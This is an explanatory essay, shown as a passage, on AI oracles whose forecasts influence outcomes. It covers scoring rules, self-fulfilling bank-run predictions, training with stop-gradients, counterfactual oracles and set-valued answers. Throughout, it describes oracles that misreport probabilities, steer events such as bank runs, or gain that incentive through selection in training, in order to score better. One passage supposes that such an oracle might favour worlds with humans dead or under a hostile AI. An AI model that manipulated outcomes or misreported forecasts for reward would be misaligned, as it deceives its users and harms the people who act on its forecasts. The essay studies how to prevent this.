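Exaggerating by 20 points costs 0.04, but it makes the outcome easier to predict, and that saves 0.08.

A small exaggeration lowers the oracle's total expected penalty. Reporting 0.61 instead of 0.60 raises the true probability to 0.605. The report is then wrong by 0.005, which adds only 0.000025 to the penalty because the rule squares the error. The unavoidable part of the penalty falls by about 0.001, some 40 times as much. The same happens at nearly any fixed point between 0 and 1, because the penalty for a small error is tiny, while the gain in predictability is roughly proportional to the size of the misreport.

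The log rule reduces the exaggeration but doesn't remove it. A report of 1 carries an infinite penalty if the event doesn't happen. The best report is about 0.82, which makes the true probability about 0.71.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that no strictly proper rule avoids this problem. For any such rule and any fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, they constructed a reaction function that has only that fixed point but gives a different report a better score. Their reaction function lies very close to the diagonal, so the event's probability ends up close to nearly any number the oracle announces. For example, if R(p) = 0.06 + 0.9p, the only fixed point is again 0.6, with a Brier penalty of 0.24. Reporting 1 makes the event 96 percent likely, which reduces the penalty to 0.04.

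They also showed that if a reaction function is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth curves, there is zero probability that any fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 is the best report. An honest optimum there requires a coincidence, such as a curve that is exactly flat where it crosses the diagonal. So having only one fixed point removes the choice between self-fulfilling forecasts, but it does not make a score-maximising oracle honest.

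Both problems appear together in their example of a newspaper whose AI predicts bank runs. The probability of a run after report p is

R(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

so the fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Under the Brier rule, 0.1 and 0.9 tie for the best honest answer, with a penalty of 0.09 each. But the best report overall is 1. It makes a run 94.6 percent likely and has a penalty of only 0.054. An exaggeration on the calm side gains less, because depositors react less strongly to changes in the forecast there. The log rule also leads to a run, with a report of about 0.97 when the true probability is about 0.94.

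### How large the errors can be

One formula covers every smooth proper rule for a single event. Let G(p) be the expected score for honestly reporting p, with higher scores better. Write g for the slope of G, and g′ and R′ for the slopes of g and R. If the best report lies strictly between 0 and 1, it satisfies

p − R(p) = R′(p) × g(p)/g′(p).

The left side is the error in the report. On the right, R′(p) is the oracle's influence, g(p) is the reward for making the event more likely, and g′(p) measures how large the penalty is for a small misreport. The error is zero if the oracle has no influence, and it shrinks as the penalty grows relative to the reward.

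For the Brier rule, g(p)/g′(p) is p − 0.5. The error is therefore at most half the slope of R, because no report is more than 0.5 from the middle. For the log rule, the ratio is never more than about 0.22. This gives the following limits:

| Steepest slope of R | Largest error, Brier rule | Largest error, log rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 points | 2.2 points |
| 0.25 | 12.5 points | 5.6 points |
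| 0.5 | 25 points | 11.2 points |

Oesterheld and colleagues checked such limits by computing the best reports for straight-line reactions with slopes from 0 to 1. For slopes up to 0.5, the worst cases reached the limits. For steeper slopes, the errors shrank again, because R was close to the diagonal and almost any report nearly came true.

The best report can be further from the fixed point than from the true probability, because an inaccurate report also changes the true probability. For the payment service, the report of 1 is 0.2 from the true probability but 0.4 from the fixed point.

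They then simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes under the Brier rule. They drew 1,000 straight-line reaction functions at random and found the best report for 948 of them, abandoning the rest because the calculations took too long. The average error was 0.100, and the middle half of the errors ran from 0.042 to 0.138. Each error is a distance across all five probabilities, so an error of 0.10 could mean that one probability is 7 points too high and another 7 points too low.

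The random reactions in the simulation gave the oracle a lot of influence. The fitted line implies that, on average, a change in the report could move the probabilities by up to 0.56 times as much. Few forecasts have nearly that much influence, so although the simulation shows that errors of 5 to 10 points are common when an oracle is very influential, it doesn't show that they would be common in practice. The position of the fixed point mattered more than the strength of the influence.

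### Rules that make honesty almost optimal

The designers can reduce this error by choosing a rule for which g(p)/g′(p) is tiny everywhere. If g(p) = e^(Kp), then g′(p) = Ke^(Kp), so the ratio is 1/K and the error is at most the slope of R divided by K. If the designers know that the slope never exceeds 0.5, choosing K = 50 keeps the error within 1 percentage point. Oesterheld and colleagues used a rule of this type to prove that, for two outcomes and a known limit on the oracle's influence, the best report can be made as close to the truth as we like.

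The rule would be awkward to use. With K = 50, a small misreport lowers the expected score about 4,000 times as much when the true probability is two thirds as when it is a half. A system trained with such a rule might predict well near two thirds and badly near a half, since mistakes near a half would barely affect its score. A human expert would be paid a few cents for good forecasts in one range and millions of dollars in another. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every rule with such a strong guarantee has this defect, and that the disparity grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

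The exponential rule doesn't remove the choice between fixed points either. Because g(p) is always positive, the rule always rewards the oracle for making the named event more likely. The wording of the question would therefore decide whether there is a run on the strained bank. If the designers ask for the probability that the bank will fail, the oracle chooses the fixed point of 0.95. If they ask for the probability that it will survive, the oracle chooses 0.70, which means a 0.30 chance of failure.

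With three outcomes, such as the bank failing, surviving alone or merging with a rival, even near honesty is no longer guaranteed. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for any fixed amount of influence, there is a size of error that no proper rule can rule out. When the influence is small, this unavoidable error shrinks no faster than in proportion to it.

A picture gives some idea of why a third outcome matters. Forecasts of three outcomes fill a triangle, and contour lines can join those with the same honest score. If the oracle misreports along one of these lines, its announcement may move the true probabilities across the lines towards a better score. To deter this everywhere, the scoring rule would need contour lines that bend very tightly at every point, but such lines can't cover the whole triangle. The problem doesn't arise with two outcomes because there is only one direction in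 which to misreport.

### Whether a trained predictor would behave this way

These results describe an oracle that works out how each possible report would change the world and then picks the report with the best expected score. Oesterheld and colleagues assume that the oracle knows R, although the people who design the scoring rule don't. An oracle that had no idea how depositors would react could not deliberately pick the announcement that starts a run. The researchers' simulations calculate the best reports directly and do not test whether a trained AI would find them.

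A system can become accurate without making this kind of calculation. Suppose designers train an oracle on thousands of past bank failures, none of which it influenced. Training could produce a system that considers the effects of its own report or one that ignores them. Hudson and Treutlein call these "consequence-aware" and "consequence-blind". Both would score the same on the historical data, so the data can't determine which one training produces. They would behave differently only once people started to act on their forecasts.

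One objection to this worry is that ordinary predictors are blind. They estimate how likely an event is from what they know, without calculating how a different announcement would change the penalty. Somebody would have to add that step. The objection is convincing for a simple statistical model of bank failures, which contains no information about its readers, but less so for a system whose broad knowledge of the world may include AI forecasts and how people respond to them. Hudson and Treutlein consider complete blindness ideal for safety but unlikely to arise by default.

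An oracle that ignored its effect on the score could still make self-fulfilling forecasts. Armstrong's *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (2019) considers a system that only predicts the next item in a series and has no reward to maximise. It too tends towards self-confirming forecasts if people see its output. Hudson and Treutlein point out that a consequence-blind oracle might model a copy of itself in the world it is predicting and so arrive at a fixed point, though nobody would know in advance which one.

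Such an oracle might announce either 0.30 or 0.95 for the strained bank, but it would not systematically favor the more predictable answer. It would also have no reason to report 1 for the payment service, where the only accurate answer is 0.6. Its forecasts could still do harm, but the harm would be an accidental result of how it reached them.

Hudson and Treutlein consider the opposite case, an oracle that takes the consequences of its answers into account, and describe outcomes much more extreme than a bank run. They argue that life is chaotic, so the most predictable worlds may be ones in which humans are dead or under the control of a hostile AI. The scoring rules do reward an oracle for bringing about such a world, but it can only choose among outcomes that one of its possible answers would cause. An oracle that reports one probability about one bank can choose between a run and no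 run, and probably little else. Causing the outcomes Hudson and Treutlein describe requires a system that gives long or numerous answers, understands their effects in detail and has users who act on them.

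## Training and design proposals that take the choice away from the oracle

Whether an oracle uses its influence to get a better score depends partly on how its designers train it. Most training changes a model's adjustable numbers a little at a time, in whichever direction lowers its penalty. When the oracle's report affects the outcome, designers can calculate that direction in two ways, which produce different oracles.

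### Training that ignores the oracle's influence

For the payment service, a reported probability p leads to a true probability q = R(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, and the expected Brier penalty is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). A small increase in p changes this penalty directly, because p appears in the formula, and indirectly, because q depends on p. A stop-gradient is an instruction that makes the training software count only the direct effect. The software treats q as fixed when it computes each adjustment to the report, although q changes after every adjustment.

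With q held fixed, the slope of the penalty is 2(p − q). Training therefore lowers the report when it is above q, raises it when it is below, and stops only when p = R(p), a fixed point. Treutlein and Hudson showed that other smooth, strictly proper rules also move the report towards q, though with varying strength.

Suppose training starts from a report of 1, which makes the true probability 0.8. If each adjustment closes half the gap between the report and the true probability, the reports fall from 1 to 0.9, 0.825, 0.769 and so on toward 0.6, the honest answer. If the software counted both effects, it would push the report from 0.6 back up to 1.

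Small adjustments can also succeed where full corrections fail. In the second crop market, where R(P) = 76 − 1.2P, full corrections moved further and further from the correct forecast. A forecaster who starts at 40 and each time closes a quarter of the gap between the forecast and the resulting price gets 37, 35.7 and 35.0, and converges to the correct forecast of about 34.5. Treutlein and Hudson's proof of convergence requires the slope of R at the fixed point to be below 1, but the slope can be any negative number if the adjustments are small enough.

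With a stop-gradient, the fixed point that training reaches can depend on where it starts. The newspaper's bank-run forecast had fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Training ends at 0.1 if it starts below 0.6, and at 0.9 if it starts above. If the designers draw the starting report uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the oracle has no preference for a run, but there is still a 40 percent chance that training will end at 0.9, the forecast that makes a run likely.

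Treutlein and Hudson still consider this safer than an oracle that optimises its effect on the world. It would be safer still if the designers could ensure that there is only one fixed point and that it is harmless.

Ordinary training on examples already works like this. The model reports a probability, the event happens or doesn't, and the software grades the report against the recorded outcome. The record is just a yes or a no, so the software cannot calculate how a different report would have changed it. Some forms of reinforcement learning instead try out different reports and strengthen those followed by low penalties. Those penalties reflect each report's effect on the world, so the payment service's oracle would learn to report 1.

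### How selection can bring the incentive back

Suppose a newspaper licenses ten models, each trained with a stop-gradient. Each model advises the depositors of different strained banks, and every bank has fixed points at 0.30 and 0.95. Some models settle on 0.30 and others on 0.95. At the end of the year, the newspaper renews the models with the lowest average Brier penalty, which are the ones that announced 0.95 and started bank runs.

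Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, used small artificial problems to test whether this happens. In the first, a learner repeatedly predicted two random numbers that both averaged zero, so the best prediction for each was zero. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for the second number, the next value of the first number would be exactly zero, which made it easy to predict. The learner could therefore accept a slightly worse score now to get a better one later.

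Under ordinary training, the learner passed the test because it hardly ever used this trick. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. With this addition, the learners often failed the test, especially when the population was large and replacements were frequent.

In the second test, a learner played a game against its own past choices. Cooperating lowered its score by half a point in the current round and raised it by a whole point in the next. The researchers set the learner to consider only the current round, so it should never have cooperated. Population-based training again often produced cooperation. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the reward for each action, did so even without a population, cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five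 runs. A learner that mostly repeats its last action usually cooperates right after it has cooperated, so it can attribute the reward from the previous round's choice to the current one.

Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the problem so that a different learner gets the later benefit. This reduced failures almost to the level of ordinary training, although cooperation still reached 20 percent in some runs with small populations. Context swapping did not work well in their third experiment, a simulated news service. There, population-based training improved accuracy faster but also changed the simulated readers' interests more.

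Because the researchers built the simulation so that recommendations would change readers' interests, it can't show how strong the effect is in real services. The learners were also tiny. The experiments are good evidence that the way designers select models can restore an incentive that each training step leaves out, but they provide little evidence of how often that would happen with a large language model.

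*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists four ways a predictor might come to exploit its influence without anyone training it to, and a stop-gradient prevents none of them. One is selection. A model might also contain a search procedure that compares possible reports by their expected scores. A model trained only on historical data might behave differently once it can tell that people are reading its forecasts. Finally, developers might replace gradient-based training with some other method.

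### Grading only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed removing the influence from every case that counts towards the oracle's reward. Their counterfactual oracle works as follows:

1. The oracle writes its answer, and a random device decides whether to erase it. Suppose it erases one answer in a hundred.
2. If the answer survives, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.
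3. If the device erases the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle according to a proper scoring rule.

The oracle can earn a reward only in step 3, where its answer cannot affect the outcome, so its best answer is its honest estimate of what will happen if nobody reads that answer. It therefore always computes a private prediction, even though people read the answer in 99 cases out of 100. It also gains nothing by talking its users into releasing it.

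The drawback is that the oracle learns only from erased answers, and people have to do without a forecast each time an answer is erased. The automatic system must be able to check the outcome, so "Will this treatment work?" is a useful question only if someone gives the treatment even when the answer has been erased. Users also must not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle might anticipate this and predict what will happen once people have read the second one's answer.

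Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read the forecast, a company's profit was 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 percent of the forecast. A perfect private prediction was therefore too low by 30 percent of its own value once people had read it. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The correct public forecast for that company would have been 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The network's error fell to zero for unread forecasts but not for the ones people read.

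Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that an answer based on the assumption that nobody will read it describes the wrong world, because anyone who reads it knows the assumption is false.

How much this matters depends on how strongly people react. Reactions to election polls seem to be weak, so the error there would usually be a fraction of a point. For a bank whose depositors watch the oracle closely, the private prediction could be badly wrong. Publishing it could even start a run, although the oracle would gain nothing from one.

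For warnings, a prediction of what would happen if nobody read it may be just what people want. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that when we ask an oracle to identify future risks, we hope its predictions will defeat themselves. A counterfactual oracle could publish a warning like the 2014 Ebola projection without losing any reward when people responded, though it would still account for any response that was coming anyway. The paper also describes a variant in which the erasures happen only inside the system's model of the world, so no real user goes without an answer, but the answers are then only as good as that model.

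Hudson's own remedy is to make predictors compete. Users first ask what would happen after each action they might take, so the forecasts no longer have to account for which action they choose. A single predictor can still improve its score by lying. Suppose the users want a project to succeed, and it has a 50 percent chance under plan A and a 25 percent chance under plan B. If the predictor is honest about both, the users choose A, and its expected log penalty is 0.69. If it is honest about B but claims that A has only a 20 percent chance, they choose B, and its expected penalty falls to 0.56. Hudson instead uses two predictors and scores each by how far it beats the other. If one forecasts both plans honestly, the other gains nothing by steering the users towards B, because B is equally easy for both to predict. Hudson proved that, with a suitable rule for acting on the forecasts, the users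 take the action they really prefer in every equilibrium. The proof assumes that the predictors know the true probabilities. The method also suits one decision-maker with a list of options better than thousands of depositors who react separately.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) divide the work between two components. The Predictor estimates probabilities from a fixed collection of past records. A separate program, the Scaffold, decides what to publish. The design is part of the Scientist AI project at the research organisation LawZero.

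The Predictor answers questions such as "How likely is this bank to fail if the system publishes a probability of q?" Its answers for different values of q give the reaction function, and the Scaffold then looks for a fixed point of that function. The Predictor can forecast the effects of every possible announcement without choosing one.

Nothing that happens after the system publishes a forecast may influence the current round of training. The developers also can't use accuracy after release to choose between saved versions of the Predictor, which keeps them from making the newspaper's mistake. They can add later events to the records for a future round, but only as ordinary observations.

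Bengio and colleagues express the Predictor's lack of interest in outcomes as a symmetry, which they illustrate with a random walk. Suppose a counter starts at zero and moves one step left or right every second. The chance of a step to the right equals the published forecast, as long as that is between 25 and 75 percent, so every forecast in this range is correct. An oracle that preferred the counter to be near 10 could steer it there with correct forecasts, by publishing 75 percent whenever the counter was below 10 and 25 percent whenever it was above.

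The symmetry condition excludes this behaviour. Left and right are equivalent in the set-up, so the forecast probability of a right step at position 5 must equal that of a left step at position −5. An oracle steering towards 10 would break this rule by forecasting a 75 percent chance of a right step at both positions. The condition rules out many hidden preferences, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that an oracle steering the counter towards zero would satisfy it.

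When there are several fixed points, the Scaffold must choose among them by explicit criteria that people can audit. It may choose the announcement with the lowest predicted probability of harm. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The Scientist AI* that it could instead pick the prediction that commits least about the future. If there is no fixed point, the Scaffold can publish the forecast that comes closest to being one.

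The Scaffold also withholds an announcement if it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount, compared with saying nothing. (The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)).) Suppose a strained bank would fail with probability 0.25 if the Scaffold said nothing, and the limit is 1. The Scaffold may announce 0.30, which raises the log-odds of failure by about 0.25, but it withholds 0.95, which would raise them by about 4.

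Someone still has to define harm, and Bengio and colleagues accept that this is a difficult moral question. They argue that the definition need not be perfect, because it affects only what the Scaffold publishes and the Predictor never learns to pursue it as a goal.

They also prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. The limit is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of accuracy before training, multiplied by the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If the share were one in a billion and the factor a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a million. They argue that the share is tiny because causing serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that the factor is modest because nothing in training rewards those errors. Both arguments are plausible, but the proof assumes that the factor is limited and doesn't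 show that it is small.

A more immediate difficulty is estimating the reaction function. Only one announcement is made about a given bank at a given time, so nobody observes what other announcements would have led to. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial cases in which forecasts influence outcomes and adding the results to the training data. Fornasiere and colleagues say that answering such "what if you said q?" questions accurately is still an open problem.

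### Answering with a set of probabilities

Heitzig's proposal builds directly on the 1954 results. He argues that the problem is the oracle's ability to choose between several correct answers, not its influence, since people consult an oracle to act on what it tells them. He removes the choice by having the oracle report a set of probabilities.

In his main example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer. Each of the answers 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would be correct if the oracle announced it, and her question gives the oracle no reason to prefer one of them.

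Let f(C) be the probability of success after the oracle announces the set C. If C contains a single number, f is the ordinary reaction function. If C is empty, the oracle has declined to answer, and Heitzig calls the resulting probability the baseline, which is 0.4 in the example.

Requiring f(C) to belong to C would keep the announcement from making itself false, but this requirement is too weak. The sets containing only 0.1 and only 0.9 both pass, so the oracle still has a choice. The whole range from 0 to 1 always passes too, although it gives the founder no information. The requirement also ignores readers who narrow the answer down. An investor who hears "0.1 to 0.9" might settle on 0.5 and act on that.

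Heitzig therefore calls a set strongly self-consistent if

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }.

Here C′ is any subset of C, including the empty set and C itself. Whichever subset people adopt, the resulting probability must be in C, and every number in C must result from some subset.

This is a weaker kind of correctness than Grunberg and Modigliani's. If the investors adopt 0.20, the probability of success in Heitzig's example becomes about 0.15. The set still contains the resulting probability, but the number the investors adopted is wrong.

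### The smallest self-consistent set

Many sets can be strongly self-consistent, and Heitzig has the oracle report the smallest. He shows that a smallest one exists with the Knaster–Tarski theorem, a result about ordered collections. Let F(C) be the set of all the probabilities that can result from adopting some part of C. A larger set has more parts, so adding numbers to C can never remove anything from F(C). That is all the proof needs:

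1. Consider every set C for which F(C) lies inside C. There is at least one, the whole range from 0 to 1.
2. Let K contain the numbers that all these sets have in common. Since K lies inside each such C, F(K) lies inside F(C), which lies inside C. So F(K) lies inside everything the sets have in common, which is K.
3. Applying F once more shows that F(F(K)) lies inside F(K). That makes F(K) one of the sets in step 1, so K lies inside F(K).
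4. Therefore F(K) = K, which means that K is strongly self-consistent. Any other strongly self-consistent set is also one of the sets in step 1, so it contains K.

The set is never empty, because it must contain the baseline. If nobody reacts to the oracle, the set contains only the ordinary private prediction.

Unlike the 1954 proofs, this one doesn't require people to react continuously, so it covers the town where everyone went to the beach if the forecast was below 50 percent and otherwise stayed home. Heitzig's construction also works for bounded quantities such as attendance. Suppose 70 percent of the town goes if the radio station says nothing, and people who hear several figures react to the midpoint between the lowest and the highest. The smallest self-consistent answer is then "0, 70 or 100 percent". This answer is correct, which no single figure could be, but it doesn't tell people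 whether the beach will be crowded.

For the startup, Heitzig chose a smooth reaction function with fixed points at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. He also assumed that ambiguity unsettles people, so that a wider range pulls the outcome towards 0.4. The oracle can build the answer up from the empty set by repeatedly adding whatever could result from the numbers it already has:

| Stage | Numbers in the set |
|---|---|
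| 1 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.40, 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.40, 0.31, 0.27, 0.23 |

Declining to answer leads to 0.40, and announcing 0.40 leads to 0.31. At the third stage, announcing 0.31 leads to 0.23, and announcing 0.31 and 0.40 together leads to 0.27. At later stages, the numbers spread downwards. Heitzig found that the final answer fills the range from 0.10 to about 0.26, with separate points scattered above it.

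The answer leaves out 0.8 and 0.9, although both would be correct if announced. The fixed point at 0.8 is unstable, and the baseline lies below it, so the process never reaches the optimistic forecasts. Heitzig therefore offers an even-handed version, the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains the baseline and every self-fulfilling number. For the startup, this set runs from 0.10 to 0.90.

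### From the private prediction to a public one

A range with scattered points is awkward to report, so Heitzig also considers oracles that may answer only with an unbroken interval. He proves that the smallest self-consistent interval runs from the baseline to the fixed point that repeated correction reaches from there. The proof assumes that the reaction function is continuous and never falls, and that announcing a range never leads to an outcome outside those that announcing its numbers individually would produce.

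When the reaction function never falls, successive corrections all move in the same direction and can't jump over a fixed point, so they settle on the first one in that direction. A self-consistent interval must contain the baseline, the outcome of announcing the baseline, the outcome of announcing that outcome, and so on to the limit. The interval from the baseline to that fixed point is enough, because announcing any value inside it leads to an outcome inside it.

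If declining to answer affects people no more than silence would, the baseline is Grunberg and Modigliani's correct private prediction, and the other end of the interval is a correct public one:

| Case | Private prediction | Public prediction | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election, slope 0.1 | 52% | 52.2% | 52% to 52.2% |
| Election, slope 0.3 | 48% | 47.1% | 47.1% to 48% |
| Startup | 40% | 10% | 10% to 40% |

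The startup example fails the second condition for some ranges, because ambiguity pulls the outcome towards 40 percent. Its interval is still 10 to 40 percent, because every announcement within that interval leads to an outcome within it.

The theorem doesn't cover falling curves like those of the crop markets. These curves also have a smallest interval, but it can extend past the correct public forecast. In the first market, where the private prediction was 60 and the correct public one 64.6, the smallest interval runs from 60 to 66 if suppliers treat a range like some number within it. Announcing 60 leads to a price of 66, so the interval has to include both.

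### What the designers still decide

In Diamond's bank example, the choice of rule can determine whether there is a run. Without a forecast, only 25 depositors withdraw. Since 25 is also a correct forecast, the smallest self-consistent set contains only 25, and announcing it does not cause a run. The even-handed version must also include 100. If patient depositors hear "25 or 100" and fear that all 100 will withdraw, they withdraw too, and the bank fails.

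The smallest-set rule tends to favour whatever would happen without an answer, whether that is good or bad. If the oracle normally answers such questions, depositors may take a refusal as a bad sign and run. The baseline and the smallest answer are then both 100. The same is true if the depositors would run without hearing anything from the oracle.

So Heitzig's rule moves the choice to the designers. He largely accepts this, and calls the decision between the smallest and the even-handed set "a real modelling decision." The rule is still an improvement on letting the oracle pick its own fixed point, because such an oracle can choose anew each time, after working out what each answer would cause. The designers choose once, before they know which banks the oracle will face, and outsiders can check that the oracle follows the rule.

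Self-consistency also limits which intervals the designers can choose. For example, they can't always use the interval from the baseline to the nearest stable fixed point. If the startup's baseline were 0.6, that interval would be 0.6 to 0.9, but an investor who settled on 0.6 would cause an outcome of about 0.54, which is outside it.

Heitzig offers his rule to Bengio and colleagues as a way for the Scaffold to choose between fixed points. Unlike picking the least harmful forecast, the rule doesn't require anyone to define harm, but it can't favor an outcome in which a bank survives over one in which it is ruined.

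The rule also depends on f, which the oracle has to estimate. If it overestimated how badly depositors would take a refusal to answer, it would start from the wrong baseline and might announce a run. As a safeguard, Heitzig proposes training the predicting component only for accuracy, with no signal from the set that the search finally selects. This removes the reward for deliberate distortion, but the predictions can still be wrong. A set of only 20 numbers has more than a million subsets, and the oracle must predict the reaction to each, although people only ever react to the one answer it gives. Heitzig lists this as an open question.

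### What a wide interval is worth

For most elections the interval would be much narrower than the ordinary polling error, so users would lose almost nothing if the oracle reported it. The interval is wide when the answer strongly affects the outcome, as it does for the startup.

In Heitzig's scheme, even an interval as wide as "0.10 to 0.90" is useful to the founder, because it means the outcome depends heavily on what people come to believe. Uncertainty about the product or the market doesn't widen the interval, since the oracle always gives a single number when its answer can't influence the outcome. The founder could respond by asking investors to commit their money before they see any forecast, which would make their expectations matter less, as deposit insurance does for depositors.

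Heitzig suggests that a safety check that now compares a single estimate of harm with a threshold could use the upper end of the interval instead. The system could then go ahead, refuse, or pass an unclear case to someone else.

An investor deciding how much money to put in needs something closer to a single number than an interval from 0.10 to 0.90. The oracle can calculate that announcing this interval will make the probability of success about 0.41. But that prediction is correct only if it stays private. If the oracle announced 0.41 instead, the probability would fall to about 0.32.
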